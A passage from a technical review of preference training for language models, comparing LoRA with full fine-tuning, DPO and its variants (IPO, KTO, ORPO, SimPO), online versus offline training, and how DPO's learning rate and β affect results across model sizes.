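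All of these tests rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, and none involved users' preferences. A reward model returns a graded score, which can carry more than one bit. If the score had 256 distinguishable levels, each answer would supply at most 8 bits, and the total of 2.6 million bits would still fit in a rank-1 adapter, so the argument is likely to hold for PPO and GRPO with a reward model.

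This argument is less convincing for DPO. Each label on a pair adds at most one bit, so UltraFeedback's labels add at most about 64,000 bits. But the student can also learn from the text of the answers, which other models wrote. In delta learning, nobody labels the pairs and the student still picks up skills and bad habits, which suggests that it learns a good deal from the text.

### PPO and LoRA on preference data

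Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, tested LoRA with PPO on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions, preferences and simulated judges. Full PPO on LLaMA 7B required eight 80 GB A100 cards. With rank-8 adapters, they needed two cards for about ten hours. Their model won 47.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, while AlpacaFarm's fully fine-tuned model won 46.7% and the SFT model both started from won 37.0%.

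The comparison is not fully controlled, because Sun and colleagues had no access to eight cards and so used the published model, which had been trained for fewer steps than theirs. AlpacaFarm's own leaderboard later gave that model 49.25%. It is safer to conclude that LoRA achieved roughly the same gain over SFT on a quarter of the hardware. The result again depended heavily on one setting, α. Using the software's default of 1 instead of 64 lowered the score by about six points, more than half of the gain.

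They also found that the KL penalty was unnecessary. The win rate without it was 48.2%, perhaps because a small adapter can't change the model much. Dropping the penalty would remove the need for a reference model. However, they could not check whether full fine-tuning would have done as well without the penalty. Judges' win rates also may not reveal whether a model has learned to exploit its reward model.

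Santacroce and colleagues reduced memory use further. PPO with LoRA still loads four copies of the model (language, value, reference and reward), which for Llama 7B took 53.2 GB on each card. With adapters, several of these models differ only in their small matrices. Their method, Hydra-PPO, uses a single frozen model with two output layers, one for the next token and one for a reward score. A first stage trains both layers together on preference pairs. PPO then adds one adapter for the language model and another for the value model. With both adapters switched off, the frozen model serves as the reference and the reward model.

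This reduced the 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB. The researchers used the freed memory for larger batches, which lowered the time per sample from 18.8 to 6.5 seconds. They had GPT-4 compare the answers of five differently trained models on four datasets. These are the average win rates against the other models:

| Llama 7B | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6% |
| PPO with LoRA | 50.7% |
| First stage of Hydra | 48.5% |
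| Hydra-PPO, one shared adapter | 46.5% |
| Hydra-PPO, two adapters | 55.5% |

Sharing one adapter between the language and value models made the result worse than SFT. The two-adapter version may have succeeded partly because of a better reward model. With the smaller OPT 1.3B, ordinary PPO with LoRA beat Hydra-PPO by 56.6% to 52.3%, so combining everything in one network seems to require a larger network. The team lacked the resources to run full PPO, so these results don't show how much performance LoRA loses compared with it.

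Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had Google's hardware and could run both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They trained Google's PaLM 2 S with a simpler algorithm than PPO and a fixed reward model for each task. The LoRA adapters covered only the attention layers. A larger model judged the outputs.

| Task | SFT | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 16 |
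|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers | 75.5% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Helpful answers | 50% | 63.0% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50% | 87% | 85% | 86.5% |
| Summaries of messages | 50% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 75.5% |
| Operating a phone | 77.7% | 81.6% | 77.7% | 86.4% |

LoRA at rank 16 averages 81.2% and full fine-tuning 80.3%, effectively a tie. This is the best evidence that LoRA works for preferences. Rank 1 averages 78.4% and did not improve the model's ability to operate a phone, so the finding that rank 1 is enough for mathematics does not hold for every reward. Rank 1 might have done better if applied to the MLP layers.

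Model size mattered here too. With the smallest PaLM 2 model, full fine-tuning won 48.4% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, while rank-16 LoRA won 31.7%. Sidahmed and colleagues call LoRA's shortfall at this size marginal, which is true of most tasks but not of Reddit summaries.

LoRA cut peak memory in the reinforcement learning stage by only 20% to 27% and made training 5% to 30% faster. Frozen models, activations and text generation probably account for most of the remaining memory use. Training the reward models involves fewer of these, and LoRA cut memory there by up to 57%.

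### LoRA against full DPO

Direct comparisons for DPO are harder to find. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports one using GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen answer and the wrong label was the rejected one.

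| Accuracy | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Full fine-tuning performed better than LoRA with either objective, and choosing between the two methods mattered more than adding DPO. LoRA also saved no time. Feng and Yang explain that training on their H100 card was limited by computing speed, not memory. But LoRA also reduces computation, so it should still have saved some time. In such a small model, the overhead of many extra small operations may have cancelled out the saving.

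There are several reasons not to apply this result to an 8-billion-parameter assistant. The task is a choice between two answers, and each configuration was run only once. In the SFT comparison of ranks, LoRA's learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning rather than ten times. The loss that Feng and Yang give for DPO leaves out the reference model. Still, the result agrees with the one for the smallest PaLM 2 model, and very small models are the ones that fit on one card without LoRA.

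Tests of LoRA on larger models have been less rigorous. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) covers DPO runs on four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4, with three random seeds per setting. Ranks 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results, which suggests that capacity wasn't the limit, but full fine-tuning did not fit in memory, so the paper could not compare LoRA with it. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares the two at 3 billion parameters, but reports the same learning rate, 0.000001, for both. The case for using LoRA for DPO on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters therefore rests mostly on results from SFT and reinforcement learning.

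### Forgetting under LoRA

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover. Researchers call this forgetting, and LoRA usually causes less of it than full fine-tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that instruction training with LoRA changes a model's token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. Sun and colleagues found that PPO made answers less factual, and that LoRA largely prevented this. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), reasoning models trained with LoRA, even at rank 1, learned to refuse harmful requests about as well as with full fine-tuning and kept nearly all of their reasoning ability.

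LoRA does not fully prevent forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), a model trained with ordinary LoRA on mathematics had lost about 5.5 points on its earlier abilities by the time its mathematics score peaked.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, traced the loss to a specific change in the weights. They used singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of directions and gives each a number, its singular value, for how strongly the matrix acts along it. Full fine-tuning mostly adjusted the directions that were already there. LoRA added strong new ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction y in the trained matrix is an intruder if

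maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε,

where the xᵢ are all the directions of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. In other words, y resembles none of them.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the intruders' singular values after training. The models became much better again at predicting ordinary text and lost very little on the new task. This is stronger evidence that intruders cause forgetting than a correlation would be. The intruders were absent when the models were trained on mathematics at a very high rank of 2,048.

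Even with intruders, LoRA typically forgot less than full fine-tuning. Some choices of α and learning rate reversed this, although the models performed almost equally well on the task they were trained on. The learning rate also seems to affect how many intruders appear. Setting the tenfold learning rate that LoRA needs a little too high may therefore increase forgetting, and a developer who checks only the target task score would not notice.

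Intruders also accumulated when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models with LoRA on a series of different tasks, and these models tended to lose more of what they had learned from earlier tasks. Training with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, each with its own adapter, is similar enough to justify testing general abilities after every stage.

### DPO without a second model in memory

Keeping a separate copy of the reference model would raise the memory needed for a rank-16 LoRA run on an 8-billion-parameter model from 16.7 to 32.7 GB, too much for a 24 GB card. There are two ways to avoid keeping this copy.

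One option is to save the reference model's probability for each answer before training, as with full DPO. At one number per answer, 64,000 pairs take up only about half a megabyte. This does not suit methods that generate new answers during training, because the reference model has to calculate a probability for each new one.

The other way to get the reference model is to switch the adapter off, as in Hydra-PPO, leaving only the frozen weights. This requires only an extra pass through the network for each answer. If SFT also used LoRA, its adapter must first be merged into the frozen weights. Otherwise, switching off all adapters gives the pretrained model instead of the SFT model.

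With the second copy gone, activations become the main obstacle, because every training example contains two answers. A trainer can process them in separate passes. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

−β · σ(−margin) · (∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)).

The two answers affect each other only through the margin. The trainer can therefore calculate the margin first without keeping any activations, then compute the gradient for the chosen answer, clear the memory and do the same for the rejected one. For answers of equal length, this roughly halves the peak memory for activations but requires one more forward pass.

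*Preference Packing* (Cho, 2026) saved memory in the opposite way, by processing both answers together. Ordinary DPO code runs the prompt twice, once with each answer. Cho put the prompt and both answers in one sequence and blocked the model from using one answer while processing the other, so the model processes the prompt only once and the results stay the same. On one GPU with rank-1 LoRA, peak memory fell by 20% to 36% and training time by about 20% on three datasets. In full DPO training of a 72-billion-parameter model across many cards, packing made training 1.53 times as fast.

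Packing saves a large share of tokens only when the prompt is long relative to the answers. With a prompt of 500 tokens and two answers of 250 tokens each, it reduces the total from 1,500 tokens to 1,000. With a prompt of 50 tokens and two answers of 1,000 tokens each, the total only falls from 2,100 to 2,050. In the second case, standard attention would take about 1.9 times as much computation as it would without packing, because its computation grows with the square of the sequence length. Cho therefore expects little benefit for reasoning models, whose answers are usually much longer than their prompts.

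## Comparing DPO, its variants and reinforcement learning in 240 training runs

LoRA lets DPO fit on one GPU, but DPO still requires preference pairs, an SFT model to start from and a reference model. Researchers have published dozens of alternative losses, several of which drop one of these requirements. A small group has to decide whether any of these losses is worth using, or to spend more and use reinforcement learning.

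### Four alternatives to the DPO loss

Let R(y) be the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). DPO's loss for a pair is then −log σ(β · (R(y⁺) − R(y⁻))), which keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens. IPO (identity preference optimization) gives the gap a target instead:

loss = (R(y⁺) − R(y⁻) − 1/(2β))².

With β at 0.1, the target gap between the log-ratios is 5. If the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3, the IPO loss is zero, and a wider gap would increase it. DPO would keep widening the gap. IPO is meant to limit overfitting, and it needs the same data and memory as DPO.

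KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses) works without pairs. Each answer needs only a mark for good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that many chat services already collect. With equal weights for both kinds,

loss for a good answer = 1 − σ(βR(y) − z),
loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ(z − βR(y)).

Here z is β times the average KL divergence from the reference model, so KTO compares each answer's change in probability with how far the model has moved from the reference overall.

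ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. Let p(y) be the typical probability of a token in answer y, calculated as the geometric mean over all its tokens, and let o(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)) be the corresponding odds. Then

loss = −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(log o(y⁺) − log o(y⁻)).

The first term is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The second raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If p is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and each term equals 0.51 when λ is 1.

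Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, kept the SFT stage but dropped the reference model. Simple preference optimization scores an answer by its average log-probability per token:

loss = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ),

where |y| is the number of tokens in y and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Dividing by length matters because a long answer has a low total probability simply from having many tokens. Without this step, one model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became long and repetitive.

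On eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20% less time and used 10% less memory than DPO. If the DPO trainer computes the reference probabilities in advance or uses LoRA, SimPO still saves time but not memory.

In four settings with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, Meng and colleagues also reported that their method, SimPO, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.8 to 6.4 points, while IPO, KTO and ORPO all did worse than DPO. They tuned every method, but researchers usually know best how to tune the one they invented.

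### Eight algorithms on four model sizes

In March 2026, Xiaoyi Li published an independent comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, using OXRL, a framework Li wrote to run 51 algorithms with the same data loading, optimizer and evaluation. About 240 runs took about 235 H100-hours, or about $705 at $3 an hour. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 7,473 problems in GSM8K's training set. The preference pairs came from the models' own solutions, while SFT used the official ones.

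The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA and the others full fine-tuning.

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
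| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

At 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points and SFT by 3.6. It used 2.8 GPU-hours to DPO's 0.33, which cost about $7 more. At 0.5 billion parameters, GRPO also improved the model but ended 1.5 points below DPO, despite using 6.1 GPU-hours to DPO's 0.07. Li suggests that GRPO did better on the larger of the two models because that model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. GRPO sampled four solutions per problem, and the model learns nothing from a group with no correct solution. Even if all problems were equally hard, a model that solves 19.6% of them would fail all four times on 42% of problems, compared with 22% for a model that solves 31.2%.

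The result also applies only to one version of GRPO, which calculates its loss token by token. A version that works on whole answers reached 39.6% at 1.5 billion parameters after one pass, and a third version broke down and scored 5.2%.

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller model sizes and first at 7 billion parameters. Li concludes that rankings on small models do not predict rankings on larger ones. If so, a group could not rely on trial runs with small models to choose a method for a larger one.

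The methods hardly differed outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but 0.54 points apart on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. With 5,000 test problems, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the MATH scores cannot be used to rank the methods. On three tests of general reasoning, the trained models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% for the untrained model.

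### Nineteen comparisons with plain DPO

The largest experiment trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO. ORPO did best, averaging 53.9%, 4.1 points above DPO's 49.8%. If the two losses were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in 1.3% of such experiments (p = 0.013).

The usual significance threshold of p < 0.05 is meant for a single comparison, but this experiment had 19. If all 19 alternatives were as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 19 = 0.0026. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is above this threshold, so its lead over DPO could be due to chance. With this correction, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

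The data are not precise enough to support Li's inference that the choice of loss function is worth about one point. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. With five runs each, an equally variable loss function would have to beat DPO by about six points to pass the corrected test, so a real advantage of three or four points would probably have gone unnoticed. The five runs also may not have been fully independent. Li discovered that the software had ignored the random seed when ordering the training data, which had made many earlier runs exact copies. In the experiment with 20 loss functions, 12 ended with the same training loss in all five runs, even though their reported accuracies varied.

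Despite these objections, the practical advice still holds for a small group, because no alternative has shown an advantage large enough to justify trying them all.

### Answer format in the GSM8K scores

The low scores at 3 billion parameters are mostly due to answers in the wrong format. The main results use strict scoring, which accepts a number only in the required format, while flexible scoring takes the last number in the text. The next table compares the two. Its 3-billion-parameter scores come from an earlier set of runs.

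| Model and training | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, none | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3 billion, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3 billion, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3 billion, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7 billion, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7 billion, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7 billion, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7 billion, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7 billion, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under flexible scoring, all three methods made the 3-billion-parameter model about 20 points worse, and at 7 billion parameters DPO ranked first and SimPO fourth of five. SimPO's rise from worst to best therefore largely reflects a change in how reliably the model formats its answers, as Li partly acknowledges.

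Li makes a similar point about the 1.5-billion-parameter models, describing GSM8K as a task on which well-structured output matters more than raw reasoning. Part of GRPO's gain from 31.2% to 58.0% may therefore come from learning the answer format the test expects rather than from better reasoning. Following a format is a small part of what users want, and the study does not measure their preferences directly.

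LoRA also complicates the comparison between model sizes. Li repeated three of the 3-billion-parameter runs with LoRA and got nearly the same scores as with full fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the two methods would match at 7 billion parameters, because formatting dominated the scores at the smaller size. The LoRA runs also used the learning rate for full fine-tuning, which is about a tenth of what Thinking Machines Lab would recommend for LoRA. This may be why SFT gained only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters.

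### One setting for every loss

Li states that each of the 20 losses ran with its published default settings, but lists a β of 0.1 for SimPO, where Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. DPO and SimPO use β differently, so a value that suits DPO can be far off for SimPO.

SimPO reaches its margin when β times the difference in average log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers equals γ. The OXRL runs set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, so the difference has to be 5, which means a typical token in the chosen answer must be e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as one in the rejected answer. Under the settings that Meng and colleagues used for their four models, the factor is between 1.1 and 2.2. Training with the OXRL settings therefore updated the model almost as strongly on pairs it already ranked correctly as on pairs it ranked wrongly.

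*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) had already reported that SimPO collapses with β at 0.1 and three passes over the data, the combination used in the OXRL runs. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), which tuned SimPO independently, recommends a β of 1.0 to 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2. SimPO's significantly worse result at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence of how it performs with suitable settings.

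### Tuned losses on chat data

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned eight losses separately, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, the datasets used to train Zephyr. On Arena-Hard, the SFT model scored 2.6%, DPO 19.0%, IPO 19.1%, ORPO 20.9% and SimPO 21.5%. The margin of error was about two points either way, so the four losses are hard to rank. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, the same four losses won between 90.2% and 91.6% of comparisons.

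One difference did hold up on the 8-billion-parameter model. Losses that compare the two answers in a pair did better than losses that push each answer up or down separately, and the separate losses scored only 13.5% to 17.3%. KTO also treats answers separately, but Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test it. Groups that have pairs have little reason to split them into single answers, though KTO may be the only option for a group with only thumbs-up data.

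Training in a single stage from the pretrained model, ORPO's main selling point, gave only 8.4% on Arena-Hard. Running SFT first and then using only ORPO's comparison term gave 15.3%, close to DPO's 17.5% in the same experiment. The separate SFT stage also needs little data, since 5% to 10% of UltraChat, or roughly 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues, was enough for at least 95% of the final score.

SimPO's lead over DPO did not hold in other recipes. Geng and colleagues tried four settings of SimPO on their best delta-learning data, and the best model averaged 62.4, one point below DPO. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an early SFT model averaged 55.7 before preference training, 55.2 after DPO, and 51.8 and 52.9 after SimPO with two settings. Length-normalized DPO, which keeps the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, reached 57.3 and became part of the final recipe. But the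 team tried six settings for that loss and only one for ordinary DPO. The six results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, so the choice of settings evidently mattered more than the choice of loss.

Results from chat training also contradict the finding that methods differ only on the task they train on. Meng and colleagues tested their models on GSM8K after preference training on general prompts. The score of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 68.7% to 64.6% with ORPO, 58.2% with IPO, 57.0% with KTO, 50.7% with SimPO and 49.8% with DPO. They suspect that the score fell less with ORPO because it includes an SFT term, though a mismatch in the chat format may account for part of the drops. Scores on MMLU hardly changed. A group that compares methods only by chat win rate could miss a drop of about 19 points in arithmetic.

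### Models under a billion parameters

Very small models are attractive because they can be trained on one GPU without LoRA and can run on a phone, but preference training seems to improve their chat answers only a little. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct with eight different losses, each for about eight hours on a single 48 GB GPU. The AlpacaEval results below have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

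| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge loss | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| Their best new loss | 36.0% | 17.1% |

DPO's gain of 1.5 points is within the noise and becomes negative after correcting for length. The best new loss function, which stops training on an answer once its log-ratio passes a fixed threshold, gained 3.1 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. It was the best of eight, so some of that gain is probably luck. Yao and colleagues started from a model that Alibaba had already aligned, which left less room for improvement than a pretrained model would have.

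Changing the loss doesn't make these runs much faster either. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) timed DPO and three variants on a 0.5-billion-parameter model with four consumer GPUs and found almost no difference. At this size, a group would probably gain more by moving to a model with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters than by looking for a better loss.

### Fixed answers and fresh ones

GRPO and PPO use a different loss from DPO, and they train on answers the current model has just written. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of these two differences. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and varied how often the model generated new answers. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training, while in online DPO the current model wrote new ones at every step. In intermediate settings, a copy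 of the model wrote the answers and received the latest weights only every few steps.

A public reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the chat answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst answers in each group. A program checked the mathematics answers. The chat and mathematics columns come from separately trained models, and GPT-4o judged the chat tests.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
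|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on fresh answers made a large difference, while the choice of loss made little. In mathematics, waiting 100 steps between updates worked as well as not waiting at all, with a score of 58.9. On chat prompts, training with that interval was unstable. The chat results may exaggerate the benefit of fresh answers, because training used only 1,000 prompts and went through all of them every 32 steps. An offline run of the full 1,500 steps would repeat the same pairs about 47 times, while the online runs used new answers each time. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, so answers grew longer during online training, and the team had to correct for length when choosing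 which version of each model to keep.

The advantage does not hold for every starting model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared UltraFeedback's fixed answers with the starting model's own answers to the same prompts, with one small model labelling both sets. The table shows the change in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model and its win rate | Fixed answers | Its own answers |
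|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr's SFT model, 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| The same model after one round on fixed answers, 20.8% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

After SFT alone, a model's answers may be too poor and too similar for it to learn much from them. Once it has learned from better and more varied answers, its own answers become more useful for training. This explanation fits the GRPO result for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. It also suggests that a small group could sensibly train on public pairs first and on the model's own answers afterwards.

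Researchers still disagree about why fresh answers help. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues in which offline training made models better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones, and larger models did not close the gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which a key factor was the separate preference model that labels the new answers. If so, a group could train such a model once and, as Zhang proposes, use its estimated probabilities in place of all-or-nothing labels on fixed pairs.

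These chat comparisons did not give each method the same total resources. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) ran a stricter test in protein structure prediction, where scoring samples can take more resources than any other step. It gave online and offline DPO the same number of scored samples. With 100 samples, the two performed almost equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71 on a scale of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every sample count. The exact numbers won't transfer to chat, but fresh sampling probably helps little there too when very few samples can be scored.

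### When extra sampling pays

The case for reinforcement learning is clearest when a program can check the answers and the model already succeeds some of the time. The reward then costs almost nothing to compute and needs no reward model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, reinforcement learning cost a few dollars more. It would help the group to first check how the model does under flexible scoring, because a clearer prompt may fix a formatting problem without training.

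The case for online training is much weaker when a group has only a fixed set of human comparisons. The group must first train a reward model to score new answers, and that model's errors carry over to the final model. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found online training better at both 8 and 70 billion parameters when the true judge could score every new answer, but cautions that this need not hold when the judge is a model trained on the same human data. The Tülu 3 team ran into this problem. Its PPO runs took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one machine for DPO (14 times the GPU-hours), and ended with a slightly lower average. The team had not tuned its reward model, so PPO might have done better with more work, but a small group is unlikely to have more time for that than the Tülu 3 team did.

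Chat training with a suitable public reward model lies in between, because the group can get much of the benefit without continuous sampling. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating one batch of the model's own answers before DPO and mixing it with existing pairs. Similarly, Meng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and kept the best and worst. DPO on these pairs raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 26.0% to 40.3%. Generating and training in separate rounds also suits a single card, because the two steps can take turns using its memory. For continuous sampling, Lanchantin and colleagues used 40 H200 cards, 32 for training and eight for generation, which is far more than most small groups have.

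However the group samples, its training data should include some problems with checkable answers. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A model trained on both chat prompts and mathematics problems scored 57.3 on MATH500. It also scored 65.6 on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, slightly higher than the model trained on chat alone.

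## Tuning DPO on five model sizes: the cost of finding good settings

In several comparisons between DPO and its variants, the result depended on a poorly chosen β or learning rate. A group using plain DPO still has to choose both values, and it usually copies them from a published recipe. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested how safe that is. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of the two settings at each size, 70 in total. Each run made one pass over about 259,000 of the preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 Instruct. They saved a copy of the model, or checkpoint, after roughly every 10% of a run and evaluated it on eleven benchmarks.

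The study used 11,849 H100-hours, including further runs on a second dataset and on three Llama models but excluding SFT and failed jobs. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $24,000.

### What the learning rate and β do

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. If it is too low, the model hardly changes in one pass over the data, and if it is too high, the model can lose abilities it already had.

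β has two effects. Let Δ be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO's loss is then −log σ(βΔ), and its gradient with respect to Δ is

−β · σ(−βΔ).

The second factor is the weight that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. With β at 0.04, the weight falls to 0.12 when Δ reaches 50, but with β at 0.01, it doesn't fall that far until Δ reaches 200. A small β therefore lets the model move further from the reference. But β also multiplies the whole gradient, so a small β makes each step smaller.

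Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separated the two effects by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The model moved furthest from the reference with β at 0.002, where KL divergence reached 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at 0.01. With β at 0.0005, it hardly moved. Adam hides much of this effect because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, but Kruzhilov saw the same stalling with Adam when β was very small. Changing β can change the best learning rate, so a group should tune the two together.

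A published β is also hard to interpret without knowing the exact loss. *Olmo 3* lists a β of 5, but it used length-normalized DPO. For a 500-token answer, its β is equivalent to 5/500, or 0.01, the value that worked best in most of the Qwen3 runs.

### A gap larger than the gain from DPO

Mahadik and colleagues measured chat quality partly with Elo ratings, where the difference between two models' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the better model would win about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, which corresponds to a 73.3% chance of winning. If that gain belongs to the best setting, the worst setting left the model about 119 points below the SFT model, which it would beat in only a third of comparisons.

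Each setting was trained only once, so the exact ranking of neighboring settings is partly luck, but a gap of 295 points is much harder to explain by luck.

Some tasks are less sensitive to these settings. When Feng and Yang tuned DPO for a small GPT-2 model that had to recognize paraphrases, changing the learning rate or β made only modest differences. The model chose between two fixed labels and had already been through nine passes of SFT, so DPO had little left to change. DPO can help or harm a model much more in open-ended chat.

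### Why the lowest validation loss is a poor guide

Calculating the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training uses fewer resources than any other way to compare settings, since it requires no generated answers and no judge. Mahadik and colleagues tested this method on 1,300 such pairs and measured the result as regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. Picking the setting with the lowest loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others. If scores were spread evenly between best and worst, a random pick would average 0.5. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst for chat.

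This is partly because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. A run with β = 0.01 and a typical Δ of 100 has the same loss, 0.31, as one with β = 0.02 and a typical Δ of 50, although the first model has separated the answers twice as far. Kruzhilov found such a pair of runs on UltraFeedback. Their validation losses were almost identical, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and their AlpacaEval 2 win rates by about 14 points.

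This can't be the full explanation, because when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and good benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five sizes. (A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.) Another common signal, the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, predicted benchmark scores very well for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but was no help for the larger three. The loss measures how well a model tells apart answers that other models wrote, not the quality of the answers it writes for users.

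### Settings from another model or dataset

Tuning a small model and applying its settings to a larger one was unreliable in this study, although it would save a lot of money. On the nine combinations of settings that all sizes shared, the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models had similar rankings for chat (correlation 0.70), as did the three larger models (correlations from 0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative.

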